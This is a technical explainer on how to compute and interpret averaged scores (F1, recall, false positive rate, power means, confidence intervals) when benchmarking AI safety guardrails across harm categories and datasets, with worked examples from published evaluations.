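Suppose a guardrail has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 on fraud, and a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 0.9 on self-harm. It misses nine in ten fraud prompts, and nine in ten of its self-harm flags are false alarms. Its F1 in each category is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.18, so its mean F1 is also 0.18. But its mean precision and mean recall are both 0.5, and the F1 calculated from those means is 0.50. Averaging precision first lets the high value on fraud offset the low value on self-harm, although this doesn't help the people who receive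 the false alarms.

Opitz and Burst prove that the F1 computed from mean precision and mean recall is never lower than the mean of the per-category F1 scores. The gap depends on how the ratio of precision to recall varies across categories, and is zero only if the ratio is the same in all of them. It can approach 0.5, and is largest when a guardrail flags almost everything in half of the categories and almost nothing in the rest. A guardrail that uses one threshold for all types of harm could plausibly show this pattern.

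The F1 of the means and the mean of the F1 scores usually differ little. Opitz and Burst simulated classifiers of varying quality on moderately uneven data and found differences of up to about 2 percentage points. When they had classifiers guess at random between two classes, one with 95% of the examples, the F1 of the means reached about 0.56, while the mean of the F1 scores never exceeded about 0.41. The two formulas also ranked the classifiers differently, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the F1 scores because people usually choose macro F1 to give rare classes equal weight, and the F1 of the means can be misleadingly high for a lopsided classifier.

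Papers often don't state which formula they used. Opitz later examined 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. One competing team reported that it had tuned its system for one version of macro F1 without knowing that the organisers used the other. If a paper reports mean precision and mean recall alongside macro F1, a reader can check which version it used by computing F1 from the two means and comparing the result with the reported one.

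A program asked for macro F1 may average the F1 scores of a guardrail's two verdict classes, safe and unsafe, instead of averaging over risk categories. In da Cruz Filho and colleagues' test of Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 is 0.846 for the unsafe class and 0.424 for the safe class, so macro F1 over the two classes would be 0.635. Micro F1 over both classes equals accuracy, as Opitz shows, and would be 0.756 (all figures calculated from the test's counts). In *RePolicy*, Jiang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by stating that they report F1 for the unsafe class only, not an average over both classes.

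### How pooled F1 can reverse a ranking

A guardrail can have a higher F1 than its competitor in every category and still have a lower pooled F1. In the invented results below, each category has 100 unsafe prompts.

| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud: true positives / false positives | 90 / 0 | 90 / 5 |
| Fraud: F1 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| Self-harm: true positives / false positives | 100 / 600 | 10 / 0 |
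| Self-harm: F1 | 0.250 | 0.182 |
| Unweighted mean F1 | 0.599 | 0.552 |
| Pooled F1 | 0.384 | 0.656 |

Guardrail A scores higher than Guardrail B on fraud, self-harm and the unweighted mean, but much lower on pooled F1. This is because pooled F1 weights each category by its number of unsafe examples plus the number the guardrail flagged. Guardrail A flagged 700 self-harm prompts, so self-harm has a weight of 800, compared with 190 for fraud. Its poor self-harm score of 0.250 therefore gets 81% of the weight in its pooled F1. Guardrail B flagged only 10 self-harm prompts, so self-harm gets 36% of the weight and its good fraud score gets the rest.

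Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), a paper on training language models, traces the paradox to the difference between averaging a metric over groups and computing it once from the combined data. It calls that difference Simpson's bias and argues that people tend to overlook it.

The pooled result may be right for some teams. Guardrail A blocks 600 legitimate prompts about self-harm, and a team that has to handle the complaints may well prefer B. But B misses 90 of the 100 unsafe self-harm prompts, which a counselling service couldn't accept. Recall and FPR for each category would show both problems, which the pooled F1 and the unweighted mean hide.

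Pooled recall can't reverse a ranking in this way if both guardrails are tested on the same examples. It weights each category's recall by the number of unsafe examples in that category, which is the same for both guardrails. If A has higher recall than B in every category, A's pooled recall is therefore higher too. The same argument applies to pooled FPR, the unweighted mean and any weighted mean with fixed positive weights. It doesn't apply to pooled precision, because its weights are the numbers of examples each guardrail flagged in each category, which can differ between guardrails.

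If two guardrails are tested on different examples, the one with higher recall in every category can have lower pooled recall. Suppose A has a recall of 0.95 on fraud and 0.50 on self-harm, and B has 0.90 and 0.40. If A's test has 100 fraud prompts and 900 self-harm prompts and B's has the reverse, A's pooled recall is 0.545 and B's is 0.850. This can happen when a buyer compares figures from two vendors' own reports. Dropping examples for which a guardrail returns no usable verdict also changes the category weights, though usually by much less.

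### Splitting and merging categories

The unweighted mean isn't affected by category size, but it depends on how the benchmark's designers divide harm into categories. Suppose a guardrail's recall is 0.9 on cyber offences, 0.9 on fraud and 0.3 on self-harm, which gives a mean of 0.70. The same verdicts would give a mean of 0.78 if the designers split cyber offences into malware, hacking and denial-of-service attacks, with a recall of 0.9 on each. They would give a mean of 0.54 if the designers instead split self-harm into three categories with a recall of 0.3 on each.

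Pooled recall doesn't change when designers relabel existing examples, because the totals stay the same. It does change if they then collect more prompts to bring each new category up to full size. With 100 unsafe prompts in each of the five categories, pooled recall would also be 0.78.

Four of the eight categories in Harsh and colleagues' list (hate speech, harassment, profanity and threats) concern abusive language, so abusive language makes up half of the unweighted mean. Another designer might have combined them into one category. If that category's recall were the unweighted mean of the four, the average over the resulting five categories would be 0.456 for EthicalEye and 0.684 for GuardReasoner, widening the gap from 0.035 to 0.228. If the designers had instead split harassment and profanity into two categories each, with the same recall in both halves, EthicalEye would lead by 0.615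 to 0.509. These figures are calculated from the published category table.

Any way of dividing harm into categories reflects a judgement about which distinctions matter, and an unweighted mean includes that judgement. Publishers can at least fix the list of categories before they see any results and keep it the same across versions of the benchmark. If they change the list, they can recompute the old averages with the new categories. A reader comparing two benchmarks should compare scores in matching categories rather than averages.

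### Averages over datasets

Many evaluations run each guardrail on several existing datasets and average the per-dataset scores, without computing category scores. The same choice of weights arises, but for datasets instead of categories.

Artificial Analysis gives equal weight to WildGuardTest (1,699 prompts), ToxicChat (5,083) and XSTest (450). It says this stops ToxicChat, the largest, from dominating. One XSTest prompt therefore counts about eleven times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. XSTest was hand-written to reveal overblocking, and 250 of its prompts are safe but contain alarming words, so a third of the headline score depends on an unusual kind of prompt.

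The three datasets also differ in their share of unsafe prompts, which is about 7% in ToxicChat and 44% in XSTest. A guardrail with a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 on both would therefore have an F1 of about 0.51 on ToxicChat and 0.83 on XSTest (calculated from the dataset sizes).

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) introduces a guardrail for text, images, video and audio and tests it on 32 benchmarks with between about 100 and 14,000 examples each. It weights each benchmark's F1 by its number of examples, citing the benchmarks' varying sizes. Artificial Analysis also cites unequal sizes, but as a reason for equal weights. Both choices are defensible, because weighting by size reduces the influence of small datasets, whose scores are noisy, while equal weights stop the largest dataset from deciding the result.

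A mean of F1 scores weighted by number of examples differs from a pooled F1. Its weights depend only on the size of each dataset, so it can't reverse a ranking that holds in every dataset. Choosing this weighted mean over an unweighted one sometimes makes little difference. For example, *RealGuard* (2026), which describes another guardrail, reports a size-weighted mean of 81.0% for the largest version of GuardReasoner over five datasets of model responses. The unweighted mean of the same five scores is 82.7% (calculated).

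The choice of average can matter much more when one score is very low. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 32 benchmarks and the same weighting, and reports harmful requests separately from harmful responses. Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model tested as a guardrail, has an average F1 of 62.76% on requests. Its F1 is 83.59% on requests that include audio and 1.13% on video alone. The unweighted mean of its scores on the six input types is 50.2% (calculated), which is lower but still does not show that the model is close to useless on video.

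The averages in that table also cover different tests. Qwen3Guard reads only text, so its average of 70.45% leaves out tests that use only images, audio or video. That average is almost 8 points higher than Qwen3-Omni's, partly because Qwen3-Omni's includes the video requests it failed on. Qwen3Guard would not help a buyer who needs to screen video.

HiveTrace's *Methodology* documents a public leaderboard of guardrails. It charts the false positive rate against the share of harm missed, using the arithmetic mean of each across the datasets in a group. The final score uses harmonic and geometric means, which are more sensitive to low values than the arithmetic mean. HiveTrace doesn't publish the number of examples in each test, so readers can't calculate a pooled score.

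Some evaluators compare two averages. *Gate AI* (2026), a report on a security benchmark, gives both pooled and unweighted F1 over its source datasets and treats a large gap between them as a reason to look at the individual sources. Jiang and colleagues likewise report a pooled score as a diagnostic beside their unweighted mean. Computing both takes almost no extra work once the counts exist. However, both averages can be high and close together even when a guardrail fails completely on a harm that is rare in every dataset.

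Harsh and colleagues' results can be averaged over their four datasets as well, which gives a third comparison of EthicalEye and GuardReasoner:

| Average recall | EthicalEye | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled over all unsafe examples | 0.603 | 0.511 |
| Unweighted over eight categories (calculated) | 0.542 | 0.577 |
| Unweighted over four datasets (calculated) | 0.331 | 0.798 |

In the average over datasets, HarmBench's 103 prompts count as much as the 31,583 unsafe examples from RealToxicityPrompts. Small datasets can change which guardrail ranks first. Qwen Guard has the highest pooled recall of the 14 guardrails, but it falls to sixth in the average over datasets because it misses 70 of the 154 StrongREJECT prompts. Those 70 misses lower its pooled recall by less than 0.002.

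An average over datasets can hide a weak category twice, first in each dataset's score and again in the average. Suppose a guardrail catches 90% of unsafe prompts in every category except self-harm, where it catches none. It is tested on three datasets of 1,000 unsafe prompts each, which contain 100, 50 and 0 self-harm prompts. Its recall is 0.81, 0.855 and 0.90, and the mean is 0.855. Even a reader who checks every published score would not see the zero on self-harm, whereas the table behind the average showed the zero in the example of two guardrails at 0.81.

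The remedy is to regroup the examples by type of harm before computing any scores. Harsh and colleagues did this with four datasets, and *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* did it with nine. Here, regrouping would put the 150 self-harm prompts in one category with a recall of 0. Regrouping requires a common list of categories, and someone has to decide how each dataset's labels fit that list. Some categories will still depend on a single dataset, as self-harm does in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark. A table showing the number of unsafe examples for each category and dataset lets readers check whether a low score comes from the type of harm or from one dataset's style of prompt.

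## Deciding whether a low category score is a real failure

A guardrail with a recall of 0.60 on self-harm and 0.90 in every other category may really be worse at detecting self-harm. But the test may also have too few self-harm prompts to tell, or the developers may not have designed the guardrail to detect self-harm. The labels could be wrong, or the evaluator could have run the guardrail with unsuitable settings. The right response depends on the cause, which is worth finding before rejecting or retraining the guardrail.

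### Sampling error

Recall measured on 100 prompts is an estimate of recall on all prompts of that type, and a different 100 prompts would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives the range of true recalls that are compatible with the observed one. Write r for the observed recall and n for the number of unsafe examples. If the true recall is R, observed recalls vary around it with a standard error of √(R(1 − R)/n). The 95% Wilson interval contains every R for which r lies within 1.96 standard errors of R. Solving for R, with z = 1.96, gives

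(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 90 prompts caught out of 100, the interval is centered at (0.90 + 0.019)/1.038, or 0.885, and extends 0.060 on each side. The next table gives this interval and three others.

| Unsafe prompts caught | Observed recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| 0 of 100 | 0 | 0 to 0.04 |
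| 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 to 0.43 |

The simpler textbook interval, r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), works badly for scores near 0 or 1. For a score of 18 out of 20, it runs from 0.77 to 1.03, and for 0 out of 5 it has zero width. The Wilson formula also works for FPR, with n as the number of safe examples.

Waibl and colleagues print a Wilson interval under every category score. They ran each system five times, but their intervals treat each category as 100 prompts, not 500. This is correct, because repeated runs show how much a guardrail's verdicts vary on the same prompts, not how its score would change with other prompts. If the 100 prompts only reword the same ten requests, they contain less information than 100 unrelated prompts, and the Wilson formula would give an interval that is too narrow.

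The intervals matter most for borderline cases. Waibl and colleagues call a category a blind spot if a guardrail's recall there is at least 20 percentage points below its overall recall. Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 0.50 on harmful manipulation and 0.70 overall, which is just enough to count. The interval for the category runs from 0.40 to 0.60, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 30 points.

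An interval for a single category is misleading if the reader picked that category because it scored lowest, since the lowest of many scores will usually look weak even when the guardrail has no weak category. Suppose a guardrail has a true recall of 0.90 in all 11 categories, with 100 prompts in each. The chance that a given category scores 0.85 or below is about 7%, but the chance that at least one of the 11 does is about 56%. The expected lowest score is 0.85, and it would be 0.78 with 20 prompts in each category.

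Checking more categories makes it more likely that at least one will look like a failure by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by widening the intervals. It divides the 5% risk of error by the number of categories, which for 11 categories raises z from 1.96 to 2.84. For a score of 83 out of 100, the ordinary interval of 0.74 to 0.89 rules out a true recall of 0.90, but the corrected interval of 0.70 to 0.91 does not.

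Chance doesn't explain every lowest score. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B has the highest recall in Waibl and colleagues' input test, 0.949 over all categories, but its lowest category score is 0.85, for hate speech. If its true recall were 0.949 in every category, the chance of at least one category scoring 0.85 or below would be about 0.2% (calculated from the published scores). The model is probably somewhat worse at hate speech than at most other harms.

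The best check on a suspiciously low category score is to test the category again with new prompts. The lowest score in a table tends to be an underestimate, because it is often the lowest partly by chance, and a fresh sample removes that bias. If recall is about 0.90, a test with 100 prompts measures it to within 6 percentage points either way, and one with about 400 measures it to within 3.

The McNemar test compares two guardrails on the same prompts by counting only the prompts on which they disagree. Suppose A catches 90 of 100 fraud prompts and B catches 83. If A alone catches 8 prompts and B alone catches 1, equally good guardrails would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. If A alone catches 17 and B alone catches 10, the figure is about 25%, even though the recalls are the same. Waibl and colleagues use this test to compare overall recall. In their input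 test, PolyGuard-Qwen and Ministral 3B both average 92.9%, but only PolyGuard-Qwen differs significantly from the leader.

### Precision of the average and shrinkage

An average is more precise than the category scores behind it. If a guardrail has recalls R₁ to R_K on n₁ to n_K unsafe examples, the standard error of the unweighted mean is

(1/K) × √(R₁(1 − R₁)/n₁ + … + R_K(1 − R_K)/n_K)

If each of 11 categories has 100 prompts and a recall of 0.90, the standard error is 0.030 for a single category and 0.009 for the mean. The mean can therefore have a narrow confidence interval even when the individual category scores are imprecise.

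The smallest categories contribute most of the error in an unweighted mean, so adding examples to them improves it most. If ten categories had 1,000 prompts each and the eleventh had 10, the standard error of the mean would still be 0.009, even though the test would have nine times as many prompts.

F1 has no formula this simple, so evaluators often use a bootstrap, which means drawing a random sample of the test examples, with repeats allowed, recomputing the score, and doing this many times. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues did so 1,000 times. Llama Guard 3 8B had a mean F1 of 0.556, with an interval of 0.524 to 0.586. The smaller version scored 0.545, with an interval of 0.512 to 0.575. The researchers declined to rank models whose intervals overlapped. That rule is cautious, since a test on the difference between two models can detect a gap even when their intervals overlap.

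Shrinkage reduces the noise in small categories by moving each score towards the guardrail's average, A:

shrunk recall = (prompts caught + m × A) / (n + m)

The effect is the same as adding to each category m imaginary prompts on which the guardrail has its average recall, A. The fewer prompts a category has, the more its score moves toward A. A common way to choose m is to take the variance of the observed category scores, subtract the part expected from sampling error, and call the remainder v. Then m = A(1 − A)/v − 1. If the categories differ greatly, v is large, m is small and the scores stay close to their original values.

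For Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B on the input test, m is about 20, calculated from the published category scores. The model's recall on hate speech would move only from 0.85 to 0.87 because that category has 100 prompts.

Shrinkage can hide a real failure because it assumes the categories resemble one another. If a twelfth category had 10 prompts and the guardrail caught none of them, its shrunk recall would be 0.63, which would make a complete failure look like a moderate weakness. The Wilson interval for 0 of 10 is 0 to 0.28, so a true recall of 0.63 is very unlikely. A shrunk score outside the category's own interval should be discarded. A score inside the interval should still be reported with the raw count, which is the safer basis for deciding whether a guardrail meets a floor.

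### Coverage gaps

A guardrail built for a few types of harm often scores close to zero on the rest. MetaHateBERT, a small hate-speech classifier in the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues, has a recall of 0.036 on violence, 0.046 on suicide and self-harm, and 0.056 on health misinformation. Recall would still be low with more prompts, since even with only 173 self-harm examples, the Wilson interval is 0.02 to 0.09 (calculated).

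MetaHateBERT's recall on hate speech is only 0.202. A coverage gap can't explain this, because hate speech is the one harm the model was built to detect. Either it is a weak detector of hate speech in these datasets, or its training data were labeled using a different definition of hate speech.

To check for a coverage gap, an evaluator can first read the guardrail's documentation. If the harm isn't in its list of categories, a low score is unsurprising. The evaluator can also compare recall in the category with the false positive rate on similar safe prompts. If the two are about equal, the guardrail isn't detecting the harm at all. If the guardrail accepts a written policy at run time, the evaluator can add the missing harm to the policy and rerun the test.

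People disagree about whether such scores belong in a comparison. Some consider them unfair to the classifier, because nobody claimed it could detect those harms. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues left the well-known guardrails ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian out of their comparison because those guardrails' categories didn't match the seven they used. They argued that forcing a match would produce differences caused by the mapping rather than the guardrails.

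The other position is that missing a self-harm prompt is a real failure even if the guardrail's documentation never mentioned self-harm, because the prompt still gets through. Harsh and colleagues rank MetaHateBERT alongside all the other guardrails and conclude that general-purpose guardrails outperform specialised ones. That conclusion is fair for a buyer who wants one guardrail to screen all eight of the paper's categories, but less fair as a judgement on specialised classifiers, since EthicalEye, a toxicity classifier, has the highest recall of all 14 guardrails on profanity and harassment.

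Both positions are right about different questions, so the best solution is to publish two averages. One covers the categories the guardrail claims to detect and measures how well it does its intended job. The other covers every category the product requires and measures how well the guardrail would protect the product on its own.

The table shows both for recall in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark. Google advertises four policies for ShieldGemma: dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Violence and self-harm count as dangerous content here, and threats count as harassment, so only profanity and health misinformation fall outside these policies. The last row is a hypothetical guardrail that specializes in hate speech, with a recall of 0.95 in that category and 0.05 in every other.

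| Guardrail | Categories covered | Mean over covered categories | Mean over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 6 | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| MetaHateBERT | 1 | 0.202 | 0.129 |
| Invented specialist | 1 | 0.950 | 0.163 |

*(The means for the two real guardrails are calculated from the published category scores.)*

The invented specialist and MetaHateBERT look similar in the last column, but only the specialist would be worth pairing with a second guardrail. If a product blocks whatever either guardrail flags, its recall in each category is at least the higher of the two guardrails' recalls, but its FPR can be as high as the sum of their FPRs. The team should then measure the pair over all required categories.

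The evaluator should take the list of covered categories from the documentation and finalize it before seeing any scores. Otherwise a vendor could raise the average over covered categories by declaring every weak category "not covered". The evaluator should also report the number of covered categories next to this average, because otherwise a guardrail that covers one easy harm could look better than one that covers eight.

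Whether a guardrail covers a category doesn't always predict its score there. ShieldGemma's recall is 0.165 on harassment, which it covers, and 0.548 on health misinformation, which it doesn't, so missing coverage can't explain the low harassment score.

### Unclear definitions and wrong labels

If many unrelated guardrails score poorly in the same category, the problem may be the category itself. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues concluded this about their own test, in which Llama Guard 3 8B's F1 ranged from 0.384 on illicit acts to 0.775 on physical harm. None of the five models whose category scores they published exceeded an F1 of 0.424 on sensitive information, harmful advice or illicit acts. The models ranged from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, so a lack of capacity seemed an unlikely cause.

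Da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the low scores on the category definitions, mainly that of harmful advice. The AILuminate standard has a hazard for specialised advice, such as dangerous medical or legal guidance, which they widened to include any harm delivered as advice. On the full benchmark, recall for this category was about 0.14. The models usually either passed these prompts as safe, because the advice didn't look harmful on its own, or labelled them as illicit acts, because they detected the crime but not the advice. The researchers propose returning to the standard's narrower definition and moving advice on committing a crime into the category for that crime.

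The explanation is plausible, but the five models are weaker evidence for it than five independent models would be. Three learned from labels produced by Llama Guard 3 8B, and a fourth is a smaller version of it. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models inherit their teacher's blind spots, so the shared weakness could have come from Llama Guard 3 8B alone. The researchers also didn't check their mapping of the original labels onto the seven categories against human judgement, and the samples for harmful advice and illicit acts are small. The teacher also had no category for the wider kind of harmful advice, which may contribute to the weakness.

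Comparing guardrails from different developers would be more convincing. In the input test of Waibl and colleagues, the hardest category is integrity and quality, which includes plagiarism, credential fraud and spam. Recall there averages 0.657 over 24 systems, but WildGuard reaches 0.89 and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B 0.88. Since two guardrails can detect most of these prompts, the definition is probably not the main reason that Llama Guard 4 catches only 47% of them.

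Labels can be unreliable even when the definition is clear. Harsh and colleagues use a toxicity cut-off of 0.5 to label RealToxicityPrompts examples as unsafe. Among these unsafe examples, Granite Guardian's recall is 0.83 on those that would still count as unsafe with a cut-off of 0.7, but only about 0.57 on the rest (the second figure is calculated from the published recalls and label shares). Many of its misses are therefore borderline examples, where people might disagree with the label. The same could be true of ShieldGemma's misses on harassment, since many of those examples come from RealToxicityPrompts.

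A direct way to check is to have people relabel a sample from the weak category, using the written definition and without seeing the guardrail's verdicts. The sample should include examples the guardrail caught as well as ones it missed, because reviewing only the misses can raise the measured recall but never lower it, which unfairly favors the guardrail. Suppose the guardrail catches 60 of 100 supposedly unsafe self-harm prompts, and reviewers decide that 30 of the 40 misses are harmless. Recall appears to rise from 0.60 to 60/70, or 0.86. If reviewers also find that 10 of the 60 flagged prompts are harmless, recall is 50/60, or 0.83, and the guardrail has 10 false positives that nobody had counted.

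If reviewers can't agree with one another, better labels won't help until somebody rewrites the definition.

### Evaluation set-up

Two evaluators can give the same guardrail very different scores. The next table compares recall for four guardrails in similar categories. In each cell, the first figure is from Harsh and colleagues and the second is from Waibl and colleagues' input test.

| Guardrail | Violence / physical harm | Self-harm | Hate speech | Sexual content |
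|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.969 / 0.950 | 0.960 / 0.820 | 0.811 / 0.830 | 0.729 / 0.980 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.807 / 0.870 | 0.815 / 0.642 | 0.328 / 0.422 | 0.297 / 0.800 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.365 / 0.964 | 0.613 / 0.865 | 0.341 / 0.712 | 0.268 / 0.807 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.697 / 0.520 | 0.960 / 0.360 | 0.650 / 0.030 | 0.643 / 0.040 |

In the first three columns, WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 each score within 0.17 of their own result on the other benchmark. Across the table, gpt-oss-safeguard gains as much as 0.60 from one benchmark to the other, while ShieldGemma loses as much as 0.62. The datasets alone are unlikely to explain these opposite changes, because the second benchmark would have to be much easier for one guardrail and much harder for the other.

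ShieldGemma's near-zero scores in some categories may be due to its need for a written policy. Artificial Analysis ran WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 with their developers' own prompt formats, but had to write a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and ShieldGemma, which are designed to receive one. In the second benchmark, ShieldGemma catches about half of the physical-harm prompts and almost no hate speech or sexual content. These scores are consistent with running it with only its dangerous-content policy. If so, the near-zero scores reflect how the evaluators configured ShieldGemma, and a buyer could fix them by supplying the other policies.

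Policy wording also affects what a comparison measures. Artificial Analysis gave ShieldGemma a single broad guideline that went beyond the four policies Google advertises. This tests whether the model can follow a wider policy, which is a harder task.

General-purpose models' scores also depend on the prompt. Waibl and colleagues gave each model the same short prompt, which asks only whether the text is harmful. In a separate trial, a longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 0.745 to 0.845 but lowered GPT-5.2's from 0.939 to 0.861. The short prompt may therefore explain some of Claude's low category scores, such as 0.486 on privacy. An evaluator who finds a low score should first rerun the category with the developer's recommended prompt or policy, and publish the exact text used.

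The threshold is another possible cause. Many guardrails score each example and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used 0.5 for every category and model, because the examples available for tuning included no harmless prompts, so tuning would have favoured low thresholds without counting the extra false positives. But a guardrail may give lower scores to self-harm than to violence even when it can tell harmful from harmless prompts equally well in both. To check, an evaluator can lower the threshold for the weak category and watch recall and FPR together. If recall rises much faster than FPR, the threshold was the problem. If they rise at about the same rate, the guardrail can't separate the two kinds of prompt, and the failure is real.

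If a guardrail has a middle label, its score also depends on whether that label counts as safe or unsafe. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, counting Qwen Guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe instead of safe raises its recall from 46.75% to 83.97%, which moves it from tenth place to first in their ranking.

The effect of counting "controversial" as unsafe depends on the examples. In Waibl and colleagues' input test, which leaves out borderline prompts, it raises the recall of Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B from 82.3% to 94.9%, and the model's FPR stays at zero. Categories with many borderline examples are likely to change most, so an evaluator should compute each category's score both ways before calling a low score a failure. If the score is low only when "controversial" counts as safe, the guardrail detected the harm, and the product's owner can choose to block it.

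Provider filters can also affect the score for a single category. Waibl and colleagues report a recall of 0.97 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on harm to minors, but Google's systems blocked about 42 of the 100 prompts before the model gave a verdict, and the paper counts those blocks as correct detections. If a product treated a blocked call as an error and let the prompt through, recall would be about 0.55 (calculated).

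## Summary scores that respond to the weakest category

Even if a retest confirms that a guardrail fails on self-harm, an unweighted mean over ten categories gives that failure only a tenth of the weight. Other summary scores depend much more on the lowest category, and the most extreme is just that category's score. They suit a publisher who needs one number for a ranking but doesn't want good results on fraud to make up for a failure on self-harm. However, a guardrail that ignores its input can rank first under some of them.

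### From the mean to the minimum

Most of these summaries belong to one family, the power means. For C categories with scores x₁ to x_C, the power mean with exponent p is

((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x_Cᵖ) / C)^(1/p)

The power mean raises every score to the power p, averages the results and raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1 it is the arithmetic mean. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which F1 applies to precision and recall. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, the Cth root of the product of the C scores. As p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Opitz defines macro averages this way, and the usual macro F1 is the version with p = 1.

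The table shows the values of five members of the family for a guardrail that scores 0.9 in nine categories and 0.1 in the tenth. The other columns show the values when some of those scores differ.

| Summary | Nine at 0.9, one at 0.1 | Weakest falls to 0 | Weakest rises to 0.2 | Other nine rise to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Geometric mean (p → 0) | 0.72 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
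| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Power mean, p = −5 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last two columns show how much each summary score rises when a developer perfects the nine good categories or doubles the score of the bad one. Perfecting the good categories raises the arithmetic mean nine times as much as doubling the bad score does. Doubling the bad score raises the harmonic mean about six times as much as perfecting the other nine. With p = −5 or the minimum, perfecting the good categories adds almost nothing.

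A single zero makes every summary in the table zero except the arithmetic mean. That can be appropriate if missing one harm entirely makes a guardrail unusable, but a guardrail with one zero and nine scores of 0.9 then ties with one that flags nothing. If the zero comes from 0 of 5 prompts, the whole result depends on those five prompts. Some evaluators avoid the problem by replacing zeros with a small constant, but the score then depends on the constant. In the example above, replacing the zero with 0.01 gives a geometric mean of 0.57, and replacing it with 0.001 gives 0.46. It is clearer to publish the zero with the number of prompts behind it. Zeros can also cause problems in software, because raising zero to a negative power requires dividing by zero. Plain Python stops with an error, while NumPy returns infinity, which the final step turns back into 0.

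With a negative exponent p, the power mean of C category scores lies between the lowest score and C^(1/|p|) times that score. With ten categories, the harmonic mean can be up to ten times the minimum, while the power mean with p = −5 can be at most 1.58 times the minimum. Keeping the summary within 10% of the minimum in every case would take an exponent of about −24, and a publisher who wants that could simply report the minimum.

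The bound also shows that power means depend on the length of the category list. If the list had 99 categories at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the arithmetic mean would be 0.89 and the power mean with p = −5 would be 0.25, up from 0.16. The minimum would still be 0.10. Adding easy categories can't raise the minimum, although merging a weak category with a strong one can.

The summaries above emphasise the weakest category only when higher scores are better. Lower is better for FPR, so a negative exponent would emphasise the category with the fewest false alarms. With an FPR of 0.02 in nine categories and 0.50 in the tenth, the arithmetic mean is 0.068 and the harmonic mean is 0.022, which makes the guardrail look better than it is. An evaluator should use the maximum, use a positive exponent (p = 5 gives 0.32), or convert FPR to 1 − FPR, the share of safe examples that the guardrail passes.

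### The exponent of −5 in toxicity classification

The best-known use of a power mean in a neighbouring field is in work on toxic online comments. Toxicity classifiers had learned to associate words such as "gay" and "muslim" with abuse, because they often appear in abusive comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed ways to measure the effect for each identity.

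Three of their measures use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1 and a random one has 0.5. The three differ in which comments they compare:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the identity.
- BPSN AUC compares harmless comments that mention it with toxic comments that don't. It is low when mentioning the identity leads to false alarms.
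- BNSP AUC compares toxic comments that mention it with harmless ones that don't. It is low when the classifier misses abuse aimed at the group.

Their test of an early version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier, shows why one measure wasn't enough. On simple test sentences containing the word "homosexual", subgroup AUC was 0.98 and BNSP AUC was 1.0, but BPSN AUC was only 0.43. This means that, more often than not, the classifier gave a harmless sentence with that word a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it. BPSN AUC for the word rose to 0.91 in a later version.

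Borkan and colleagues warned that any single metric would probably hide essential information, and they didn't combine the identities with a power mean. But a competition needs one number to rank its entrants. When Jigsaw released the data through a contest on Kaggle in 2019, the organisers took the power mean of each of the three AUCs over nine identities, with p = −5. They combined the three kinds of error only in the final score, which gave a quarter of the weight to each of these means and to the overall AUC.

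Later researchers kept the exponent. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019) used −5 because the competition had suggested it, and *bias auc*, a software implementation of the metric, uses it by default. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) applied the metric to ten communities targeted by hate speech, but credited the power mean to Borkan and colleagues, whose paper doesn't contain it.

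Kumar and Kumar (2021), in *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection*, explain briefly that the exponent encourages attention to subgroup bias as well as to the overall AUC. This justifies a negative exponent but not −5 in particular. They also print the value as 5, presumably omitting the minus sign by mistake, since a positive exponent would emphasise the identities on which a classifier does best.

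Kumar and Kumar's results show that the exponent can make little difference in practice. For one of their larger models, subgroup AUC ranges from 0.863 for comments mentioning gay or lesbian people to 0.962 for comments mentioning Christians. The arithmetic mean over the nine identities is 0.917, and the power mean with p = −5 is 0.913 (both calculated from the published scores), which is still 0.050 above the lowest score. Ranking the models by the competition's score instead of overall AUC also changes little. Of the 24 models they trained, the one with the highest overall AUC comes second on the competition's score, 0.0001 behind the top model. They suggest that the two rankings agree partly because the competition's score includes the overall AUC.

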